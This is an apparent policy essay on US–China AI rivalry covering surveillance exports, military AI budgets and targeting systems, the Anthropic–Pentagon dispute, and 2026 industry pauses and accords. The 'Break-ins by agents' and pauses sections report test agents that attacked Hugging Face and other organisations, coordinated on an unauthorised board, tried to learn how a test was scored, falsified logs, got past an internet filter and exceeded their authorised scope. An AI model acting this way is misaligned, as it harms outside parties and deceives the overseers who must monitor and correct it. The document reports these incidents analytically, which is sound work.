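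Elections tended to become less free and fair in countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, an increase of one standard deviation in these purchases was associated with a fall of 0.5 to 0.7 points on an index of election quality. This is a large fall, since countries typically differ by about 0.7 points on the index. The economists interpret both the purchases and the decline as results of governments tightening control, and do not claim that the technology caused the decline.

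American technology was associated with a decline of almost the same size, though the estimate is much less certain. This doesn't fit well with the idea of a contest between two kinds of technology, because a government that wants to tighten control can apparently use American products too, even if it buys Chinese ones more often.

The paper's most striking figure has the weakest support. Among autocracies and weak democracies, only one of the 21 that imported more Chinese surveillance AI than the median during high unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five, even if the imports had no effect.

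The data also miss deals that neither side announced. American companies might be more reluctant than Chinese ones to announce sales to autocrats, although some have, including one that publicised a deal with Kuwait. When the economists left American exports out of the comparison between China and the rest of the world, the results were very similar. The data include some deals with private companies, and they count a system that a government bought to catch thieves the same as one bought to find protesters. The records end in 2021, before the spread of chatbots.

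### The research behind the products

Surveillance companies in both countries draw on published research in computer vision, which teaches machines to interpret images. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and Owens (2023) used patent citations to link this research to more than 11,000 surveillance patents. Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues published an expanded study in Nature in 2025, covering more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* The number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

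The United States and China produced far more of these computer-vision papers than any other country, according to Nature Asia's summary. In a random sample, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents involved extracting data about people. Many papers obscured this by calling people "objects". In an earlier version of the study, Kalluri and colleagues described surveillance as a norm of the whole field. In every country, institution and branch of computer vision they examined, most of the papers that led to patents led to surveillance patents.

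Many patented inventions never reach the market, however. Data about people is also a much wider category than police surveillance. For example, it includes the data driverless cars use to detect and avoid pedestrians. The study is good evidence that American and Chinese researchers have supplied ideas to the same industry, but much weaker evidence of who ends up under surveillance.

### Language models as monitors and censors

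Police can use facial recognition to identify people in a street. Language models can also read what people write, which once required many human censors, and summarise it for officials. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in 2025 that Chinese technology companies were using AI to find and remove forbidden posts, while human reviewers still handled difficult cases. It also reported work on models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, which would let officials monitor conversations that few Chinese censors can read.

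OpenAI's reports on banned accounts provide some direct evidence. In February 2025 it described users, probably in China, who had asked ChatGPT to help with code and sales material for a tool that monitored social media. The users claimed that the tool sent reports about protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. The tool seemed to run on an open-weight model, possibly Meta's Llama. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that another user had sought help planning a system to track the movements of Uyghurs and other people the police considered high-risk.

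These cases show what some people wanted to build, but sales pitches may be exaggerated and plans may never get funding. OpenAI could not confirm that the tools worked as described. It sees only its own users and chooses which cases to publish, so its reports cannot show how common such uses are. As an American company, it also has a commercial interest in drawing attention to Chinese misuse. Even so, the users were using American products for Chinese surveillance work, and one of those products was apparently a model that its maker could not withdraw.

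### American suppliers and American agencies

American companies were involved in China's surveillance system much earlier. A 2025 Associated Press investigation, based partly on leaked documents, found that American firms had sold and helped design technology for Chinese police over several decades. IBM, for example, had worked with a Chinese defence contractor on policing systems. Some of the American technology helped police flag people as threats before they had done anything. The companies said they had complied with the law. Chinese suppliers, which developed in a market that American products had helped create, have since replaced much of this technology.

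The United States also uses AI surveillance on people within its borders. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, hired the data-analysis company Palantir to build a system for choosing whom to arrest and tracking their cases. ICE has also paid for Clearview AI's software, which compares a photo of a face with billions of pictures the company copied from websites without asking the people in them.

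American agencies have bought personal information, including the locations of mobile phones, from data brokers, companies that collect and sell such information. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Some agencies believed the ruling did not apply to data they bought. Language models could make these purchases more useful by combining scattered records into a profile of each person. Mass surveillance of Americans was one of the issues in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

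People in the United States can challenge these practices in court, and journalists can report on them without going to prison. Opponents have used these freedoms to win restrictions on Clearview. These are important differences from China, but they come from American law and politics, so they don't protect people abroad when an American company sells the same software to their police.

The two studies by Beraja and colleagues cannot show how much surveillance AI American agencies buy from American companies. One covers only Chinese purchases, and the other covers only trade between countries, so a sale from Palantir to ICE appears in neither. Research on this subject therefore measures repression in China and Chinese exports much better than it measures surveillance in the United States. Someone who read only these studies could easily underestimate how much AI surveillance democracies have.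 Feldstein's index, which included domestic use, found AI surveillance in a larger share of advanced democracies than of closed autocracies.

### What a ban on Chinese exports would change

Beraja and colleagues found no consistent decline in the quality of elections in mature democracies that bought Chinese surveillance technology. A decline would be expected if the danger lay mainly in the technology, so the buyer's political system seems to matter more than the seller's. Chinese companies' products may still suit autocrats especially well, because Chinese police paid for many of them in response to protests, but the economists could not test this directly.

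If Chinese exports were banned, a government that fears protest could still buy from the many other countries that already provide most of this trade, although it might have to pay more or accept a less suitable system. Beraja and colleagues suggest broader controls, like those on goods with both civilian and military uses, which would also cover American, German and Israeli companies. These controls would still not affect domestic purchases, such as those by a police department in Heilongjiang or by ICE.

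Commercial demand would also keep the industry going. Half of the extra software that followed Chinese police contracts was for ordinary businesses, and a company that can sell facial recognition to shops doesn't need the next police order to survive. Clearview and the data brokers built on pictures and location records that other companies had collected for their own purposes. Surveillance is cheap for governments partly because advertisers, shops and phone users have already paid for much of the technology.

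## Military budgets, contracts and use in war

Armed forces, like police, can buy AI whose development civilian customers have largely paid for. Police use it mostly on people in their own country, while armies prepare to fight rivals, so military records should reveal more about competition between states. Budgets show what a government plans to buy and contracts show the suppliers, but neither shows how well the systems work in war. Evidence on that comes mostly from armies, suppliers and anonymous officers.

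### The American budget request

In April 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Congress for $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the money like this:

| Purpose | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|
| Buying drones and other unmanned systems | $16.9 billion |
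| Defence against enemy drones | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion |
| "Collaborative autonomy", or machines that work together | $4.5 billion |
| Training, staff and upkeep for autonomous systems | $4.3 billion |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" (details classified) | $2.4 billion |
| Projects to speed up the use of AI | $0.5 billion |

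Much of this money is not for AI. The first five rows add up to $53.6 billion for drones. Collaborative autonomy, the item most clearly about machines acting on their own, is 8 per cent of that. The rest could also pay for drones that a pilot steers by radio and for interceptors that shoot drones down. The largest sum clearly for AI is the $46 billion for computing centres, including container-sized ones that can travel with troops.

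Most of the drone money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose budget would rise about 240-fold, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. Bloomberg, as quoted by DroneXL (2026), called this the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The group replaced Replicator, a Biden-era programme to field large numbers of cheap drones, which had struggled to meet its targets.

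Congress may not provide the money. Only $1 billion of the group's request is in the ordinary budget, according to Puresource News. The rest depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. Congress had not advanced the reconciliation package when the Senate's defence bill appeared in November 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee would give the group an additional $3 billion, according to its *Defense, 2027* summary. Together with the $1 billion in the ordinary budget, that is less than a tenth of what the Pentagon wanted. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that House appropriators called the Pentagon's funding plan "risky and uncoordinated". Temporary government funding runs out on 11 December.

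A request for extra money is weak evidence of the Pentagon's priorities, because the Pentagon gives up nothing by making it. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to pay for drones if Congress refuses. Making that trade would be much stronger evidence. Cheap drones can also spread without a budget of this size. An initiative that began in December 2025 is meant to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each.

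### What is known of China's spending

China publishes a total for its defence budget but no figure for military AI. The best-known estimate comes from *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They examined purchases that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, made public in 2020, and estimated that it spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. This estimate predates ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it is a poor guide to spending in 2026.

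The Chinese figure of $1.6 billion and the American figure of $102.5 billion are not comparable. The first is an estimate of purchases in 2020 and omits secret programmes, while the second is a request for 2027 that includes interceptors and supply lines. Prices also differ, since a Chinese factory can make a small drone for much less than an American factory can.

The American and Chinese armed forces also use AI that others paid to develop. American laboratories spend investors' money on models that the Pentagon can buy for a small fraction of what they cost to develop, and a Chinese university can do research for the PLA in a laboratory that a civilian ministry built. A country's military budget therefore leaves out most of the spending on the AI its armed forces could use.

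### The Pentagon's suppliers

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. In May 2025 it had raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract for the Maven decision-support system by $795 million to almost $1.3 billion, which is more than the four other companies' ceilings combined.

A language model is of little use to a commander until someone connects it to satellite images, intelligence reports and lists of available weapons, and gives staff a secure way to use it. Palantir does this work, and Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks partly through a partnership with the company. The firm that connects a model to these systems is harder to replace than the supplier of any one model.

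### Military-civil fusion in practice

China's policy of military-civil fusion has roots in the early 1980s, under Deng Xiaoping, although people associate it mainly with Xi Jinping (Engelke and Weinstein, *Assessing China's approach to technological competition with the United States*, 2023).

The best evidence of how China's military-civil fusion works comes from contracts. In the CSET report *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts, sorting them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are companies that report no state ownership.

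Nontraditional vendors made up nearly three quarters of the repeat winners, but state-owned enterprises and research institutions with long-standing military ties still lead. Army Recognition reports that the nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, or about three each. If every notice had one winner, the 90 or so other repeat winners won about 870, or almost ten each. These counts don't measure the value of the contracts.

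Most of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010 and sell commercial products that also have military uses. One example in Defense One (2025) is JOUAV, which sells vertical-takeoff drones and software that combines data from heat sensors. A crew with no military training could use them from a fishing boat to find ships at night, far beyond the horizon. Shanghai Jiao Tong University also won 14 AI-related defence contracts in the two years, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that links many sensors to many weapons. Others were for tracking fast-moving targets and quickly designing underwater drones.

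Published notices leave out secret contracts, which probably include some of the most important work. A company that mentions no state ownership on its website may still have state investors. A contract to build a kill web does not show that the system works or that any unit has learned to use it.

Other CSET studies point to bottlenecks. *Silicon Twist* (2022), by Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu, identified 97 AI chips in the PLA's purchase records, nearly all designed by American companies. The records predate the export controls of October 2022, so they show why Washington thought controls might hurt the PLA, but not whether they did. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed articles by Chinese defence experts, who worried about gathering good military data, protecting networks from attack, and testing AI well enough to trust it. China has not fought a major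 war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own.

The 2020 contracts also provided little evidence for fears that China was handing decisions over to machines. Command systems and automated targeting software were the least common of the seven kinds of purchase that Fedasiuk and colleagues studied, and most of these systems supported human decisions. The kill-web contract suggests that the PLA has since become more interested in linking sensors and weapons, though one contract does not establish a trend.

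### From a sensor to a strike

American officers have described in some detail how they use Maven, so it is a good example of how a decision-support system works. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to make software that could find objects in drone video. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (CSET, 2024) studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the later Maven Smart System. A typical targeting chain has these steps:

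1. Satellites, drones and other sensors send in images and signals.
2. Software marks possible military objects, such as a vehicle that looks like a tank, and puts them on a map.
3. An analyst checks each object against the image and other intelligence.
4. Staff propose it as a target, check for protected sites such as hospitals and estimate the harm to civilians. Military lawyers advise them.
5. Software suggests a weapon that is within range and suitable.
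6. A commander approves or rejects the strike, and the order goes to the unit that will fire.
7. New images show whether the strike hit.

Humans make the decisions at steps three, four and six, but the software influences what they see and how much time they have. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time and less than 30 per cent in snow. One officer estimated that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which would give him 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes.

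Probasco found that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of the more than 2,000 targeting staff used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The evidence comes mainly from exercises and from the corps itself, which had reasons to want the system to succeed. If the comparison is roughly right, Maven saves a great deal of work but also removes many of the people who might have noticed a mistake.

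### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI mostly steers drones through the last part of their flight if jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. The pilot has already selected a target on a screen, and a small onboard computer keeps the drone on course by comparing the camera's view with a stored image of the target.

In a 2025 report for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar wrote that AI guidance raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10 or 20 per cent to 70 or 80 per cent. The figures come from the Ukrainian side, not from a controlled trial, and units may save guided drones for better pilots and easier targets. Bondar estimated that about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, or 0.5 per cent, had such guidance. Their number has probably grown since.

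Outsiders could verify only part of Ukraine's account of its attack on Russian airbases in June 2025. Ukraine's security service hid drones in lorries and launched them near the bases. It said that some of the drones lost their signal and finished the mission using AI. Satellite images confirmed that the drones had destroyed aircraft, though fewer than Ukraine claimed. Images of the wreckage cannot show whether a pilot or a computer was steering the drones at the end.

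### Target lists in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to identify people to kill in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender used surveillance data to score people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and that it marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Another system, the Gospel, proposed buildings to bomb.

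According to these officers, a human approved each strike but might spend only about 20 seconds on it, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They said a sample check had found that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

The army denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts must examine every target independently. Both sides agree that the software existed and that humans took part, but they disagree about how much the humans relied on it. Several officers gave similar accounts, which makes them more credible, but no independent investigator has published an examination of the system or its records.

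The officers also said commanders allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one low-ranking militant. If so, people chose that limit, and the software let the army apply it to far more targets than analysts could have found by hand.

### The war with Iran

American and Israeli strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon still used Claude to support operations in the war, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Washington Post reported in March that Maven, which had Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

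Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, confirmed that they were using AI to sort through large amounts of data and said that humans would always make the final decision to fire. The general use of AI is therefore well confirmed, but reports of Claude's role rely mostly on anonymous sources. There is no public record of which strikes were first suggested by software or how long anyone spent checking them.

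On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than a hundred people, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry blamed outdated information about the site, which had once been part of a neighbouring military base. Nobody has shown publicly that AI chose this target. The case is still relevant to AI because speeding up targeting also speeds up the use of outdated information, unless someone has time to check it.

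### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest test so far of whether an AI company can restrict how a state uses its models. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's staff, the Pentagon demanded access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

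The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it has bought. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes operational decisions but said that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he also argued that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons. The word "lawful" mattered because it could cover using Claude to analyse the location records that some agencies buy without a warrant.

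On 27 February 2026, the day Trump issued his order, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The government had previously reserved this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Formal notices under two laws followed in March. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. These limits sound similar to Anthropic's, but OpenAI tied them to existing law and policy, which leaves the government more room to decide what the limits allow.

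Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California called the government's supply chain designation of Anthropic "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had punished the company for criticising it. Anthropic won four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. But the ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*.

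In September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law by two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but said that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as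 supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

Almost any software company can send updates and restrict how customers use its product, so the majority's reasoning could reach far beyond Anthropic. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that seventeen former officials supported the request and warned of a threat to all defence contractors. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) thinks the full court will probably grant a rehearing, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

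The Pentagon used the months of litigation to find replacements. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that by September it was about to finish moving classified work from Claude to other companies' models. On 20 November Emil Michael said that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions that go well beyond the two limits in the company's petition. He may have meant the terms for ordinary customers. If the petition is accurate, Anthropic had offered the Pentagon far looser terms.

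Anthropic could afford to refuse. Its contract was worth at most $200 million, about one day's revenue for the company by the third quarter of 2026, and in November the company listed on the stock market at a value of almost $2 trillion. The label did more financial damage, costing billions of dollars in lost business according to Anthropic. A company that depended on military sales would have found it much harder to refuse.

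Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of some work but did not prevent the work, because the Pentagon could turn to competitors. Similarly, Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit in September 2025, after the Guardian reported that the unit used them to store Palestinians' phone calls, but the unit had reportedly already begun to move its data elsewhere. A supplier has some leverage while a government looks for a replacement, which helps explain why the Pentagon used Claude in a war after calling Anthropic a security risk. Stopping a use altogether would require every capable supplier to refuse or legislators to prohibit it.

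### Whether it is an arms race

One test for an arms race is whether each country's spending responds to the other's. When one buys more weapons, the other should soon buy more too, preferably weapons that counter its rival's, and it should slow its buying when its rival does. If each country's spending instead follows its own wars or the needs of its industries, spending may rise in both at once without any race between them.

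The United States has responded to China at least once, when the Biden administration announced Replicator in 2023 to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops with cheap drones. But the very large request for drones came in 2026, after four years of full-scale war in Ukraine and several weeks into the war with Iran, and no known jump in Chinese spending preceded it. More than a quarter of the drone money is for defence against drones, intended to protect over 250 sites. Those defences would be useful against Iran or a small armed group as well as China. The Pentagon also has the industrial aim of giving American drone makers enough orders to expand.

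The test is harder to apply to China. Its official defence budget grew by between 6.6 and 7.2 per cent every year from 2020 to 2025, which looks more like a steady plan than a series of reactions, although the share spent on AI could still have risen sharply. McFaul and colleagues' contract notices cover only two years, too short a period to compare with changes in American spending. China's leaders measure the PLA against the American armed forces, which they want it to match and eventually surpass, but military-civil fusion began long before the present rivalry over AI. China's clearest response has been in industry, where American chip controls made Beijing push harder for chips of its own.

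Russia and Ukraine each change what they buy within months in response to what the other has just done. Jamming by each side gave the other a reason to put guidance on board its drones, and both also turned to drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot block.

The test can miss a race between the United States and China if either government keeps its response secret or arms against what it expects its rival to build, as American planners did in the missile gap. The figures could also look like a race if both governments raised spending because of what they saw in the war in Ukraine. The two countries plan with each other in mind, but the public record does not establish that each one's spending on military AI drives the other's.

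### AI outside the armed forces

Even if Congress approved all $46 billion for military AI infrastructure, that would be less than 6 per cent of the roughly $800 billion that Rhodium Group expects companies to invest in American data centres in 2026. Most AI is a civilian product, and some of its most dangerous abilities come with ordinary commercial development, so they cannot be predicted from weapons budgets. In May 2026, for example, Emil Michael called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it is so good at finding and repairing weaknesses in software. Finding them can also help an attacker.

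An organisation must also be able to use the money and technology it has. Replicator had high-level support and a simple goal, yet it fell behind schedule and repeatedly failed tests. Maven needed years of work with soldiers before a single corps could use it well. The US Army now lets warrant officers specialise in robotics to keep their skills in the service and have them teach others. Such posts cost almost nothing compared with a data centre, but Ding and Dafoe's study of electricity suggests that they may affect military strength as much.

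Thinking of military AI mainly as killer robots may also lead people to overlook other sources of accidents. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover a system like Lavender as long as an officer approves each name, however brief the review. It also would not cover a general model with access to computer networks, which could do great damage without firing anything, either at a criminal's request or because its developers had lost control of it. An AI disaster on the scale of a war, if one ever happens, could begin in a company's data centre during work unrelated to the armed forces.

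## Pauses, accords and talks between rivals

People who describe AI as a race often say that nobody in it can risk slowing down. In 2026 *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, broke into outside systems without permission, which gave companies and governments a strong reason to slow down. Their reactions are better evidence of how much freedom competition leaves them than their earlier statements.

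### Giving up the promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model also takes fewer precautions when its lead is small.

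Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety, so its decision is good evidence that AI companies feel pressure to keep going. It is weaker evidence that they can't resist the pressure, since a company can blame its competitors for a change it wants for commercial reasons.

The US government postponed an order on AI safety in May 2026, citing the race as a reason. That month the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was in talks with China about safeguards for the most powerful models. Like Anthropic, he treated caution as dependent on having a lead. He did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected the United States to put its own practices and values into the safeguards and then "roll those out to the world".

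### Break-ins by agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Between 11 and 13 July some of them attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR, which tests frontier models, published an investigation in August. OpenAI had meant to isolate the roughly 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The agents also falsified logs to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

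Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models, Mythos 5, had made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

### What the companies stopped

By the end of August both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work, although Transformer had covered Anthropic's new policy under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses". Several of the pauses affected *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. The details below come mainly from the companies' own posts, such as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and from news agencies.

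| Company and date | What set off the pause | What the company stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | It could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Not stated |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, but its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
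| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Its models' break-ins during tests | Cyber tests with outside organisations, and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, announced by 25 September | An agent got past an internet filter on 20 September | Other training and testing of its most capable models, and running them with tools | Until it is confident of additional safeguards |
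| OpenAI, reported 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | The public release planned for October | No new date given at the time |

Reports differ about the cause of the pause in late September. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's own report, traced it to the agent that got past the filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

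OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and DeepSeek all did so in August. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident that led OpenAI to halt its training. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but restricted access at first. Meta delayed one of its Muse models, but it cited its own concerns about safety and security, not solidarity with OpenAI.

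The claim that nobody can slow down is therefore false as stated. OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models while strong competitors were releasing new ones, without a promise that they would stop too. Giving up the October release probably hurt the company most, because customers who wanted a better model could go to Anthropic or Google.

A weaker version of the claim fits the record better: competition keeps pauses short. OpenAI resumed its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September it named Astra as its first model to reach the critical level of hacking ability, and two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers. OpenAI had taken precautions, since the version for the general public refuses advanced hacking requests. But the pause lasted only two weeks, while closed American models lead open Chinese ones in hacking skills by six or seven months, so the US could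 have taken many such pauses without falling behind China.

The companies also had selfish reasons to stop. A developer whose agents attack other people's computers may face lawsuits, lose customers and provoke new laws. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in September. Fixing the problem may have been the best business decision as well as the most cautious one. The pauses count against the idea that competition always rewards speed, but they don't show that a company would stop if the danger fell mainly on other people.

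All of these pauses followed a break-in, a failed test or a warning about a particular model. Waiting for such signs works if early failures are small enough to learn from, but it gives no protection if the first failure is a catastrophe, which is what people worried about existential risk fear most.

### Calls for a common pace

Two documents called for the industry to control its speed. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees, could not bind any company, but laboratories compete for a small number of skilled researchers, so their managers have some reason to listen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI was starting to improve itself "across the industry".

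Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which makes a laboratory easier to monitor but doesn't slow it down. The other two measures could, but they depend on other companies and governments. Anthropic treated the situation as a trust dilemma and would not hold back alone.

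Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" but is not reported to have promised anything. On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, pointing to Meta's delay of its own model. His example challenges both Amodei and those who want to race, because it suggests that a company can be careful without waiting for its rivals. But Meta chose its own threshold for when a model was dangerous enough to delay, and a less careful company could choose one so high that it never delayed a model.

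A common pace also raises commercial concerns. It would favor whichever company is ahead when it starts, and Anthropic had the most revenue. Competitors who agree to delay their products may break antitrust law unless a government approves the arrangement.

President Trump showed no interest in approving one. By 14 September he had rejected guardrails for AI, saying the only guardrail needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Axios reported. Yet on 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject.

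The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". Published accounts mention no requirement that companies slow down, and on the day he signed it Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. The accord could still be useful if the auditors are independent and can publish bad news. Companies would then find it harder to hide that they had skimped on safety, and would have less reason to fear that they were the only ones being careful. Auditors who report privately to a company's board would do little to reassure its rivals.

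### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their own accounts of the meeting, so there was no doubt about what they had agreed. But the statement was not a treaty, and neither side can inspect the other's command system. It is also easy to keep, since no leader is eager to give up control of that decision. It leaves open how far AI may shape the decision by sorting warnings and recommending a response.

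The next agreements came under Trump, who met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Beijing summit, specialists consulted for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought the new channels for dialogue were promising but uncertain. American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI again just before the September summit, during trade talks that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

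The White House announced the outcome in a fact sheet on 25 September, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes in part. The two countries had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would meet again by November, and had agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. Chinese state media confirmed the next day that the two sides had agreed on a hotline, according to UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces.

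The two governments used different names for the dialogue. The White House said both leaders would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while Beijing's statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference matters mainly because a reader of the American text could easily conclude that the governments had begun negotiating about superintelligence in the stricter sense, which the published sentences do not show.

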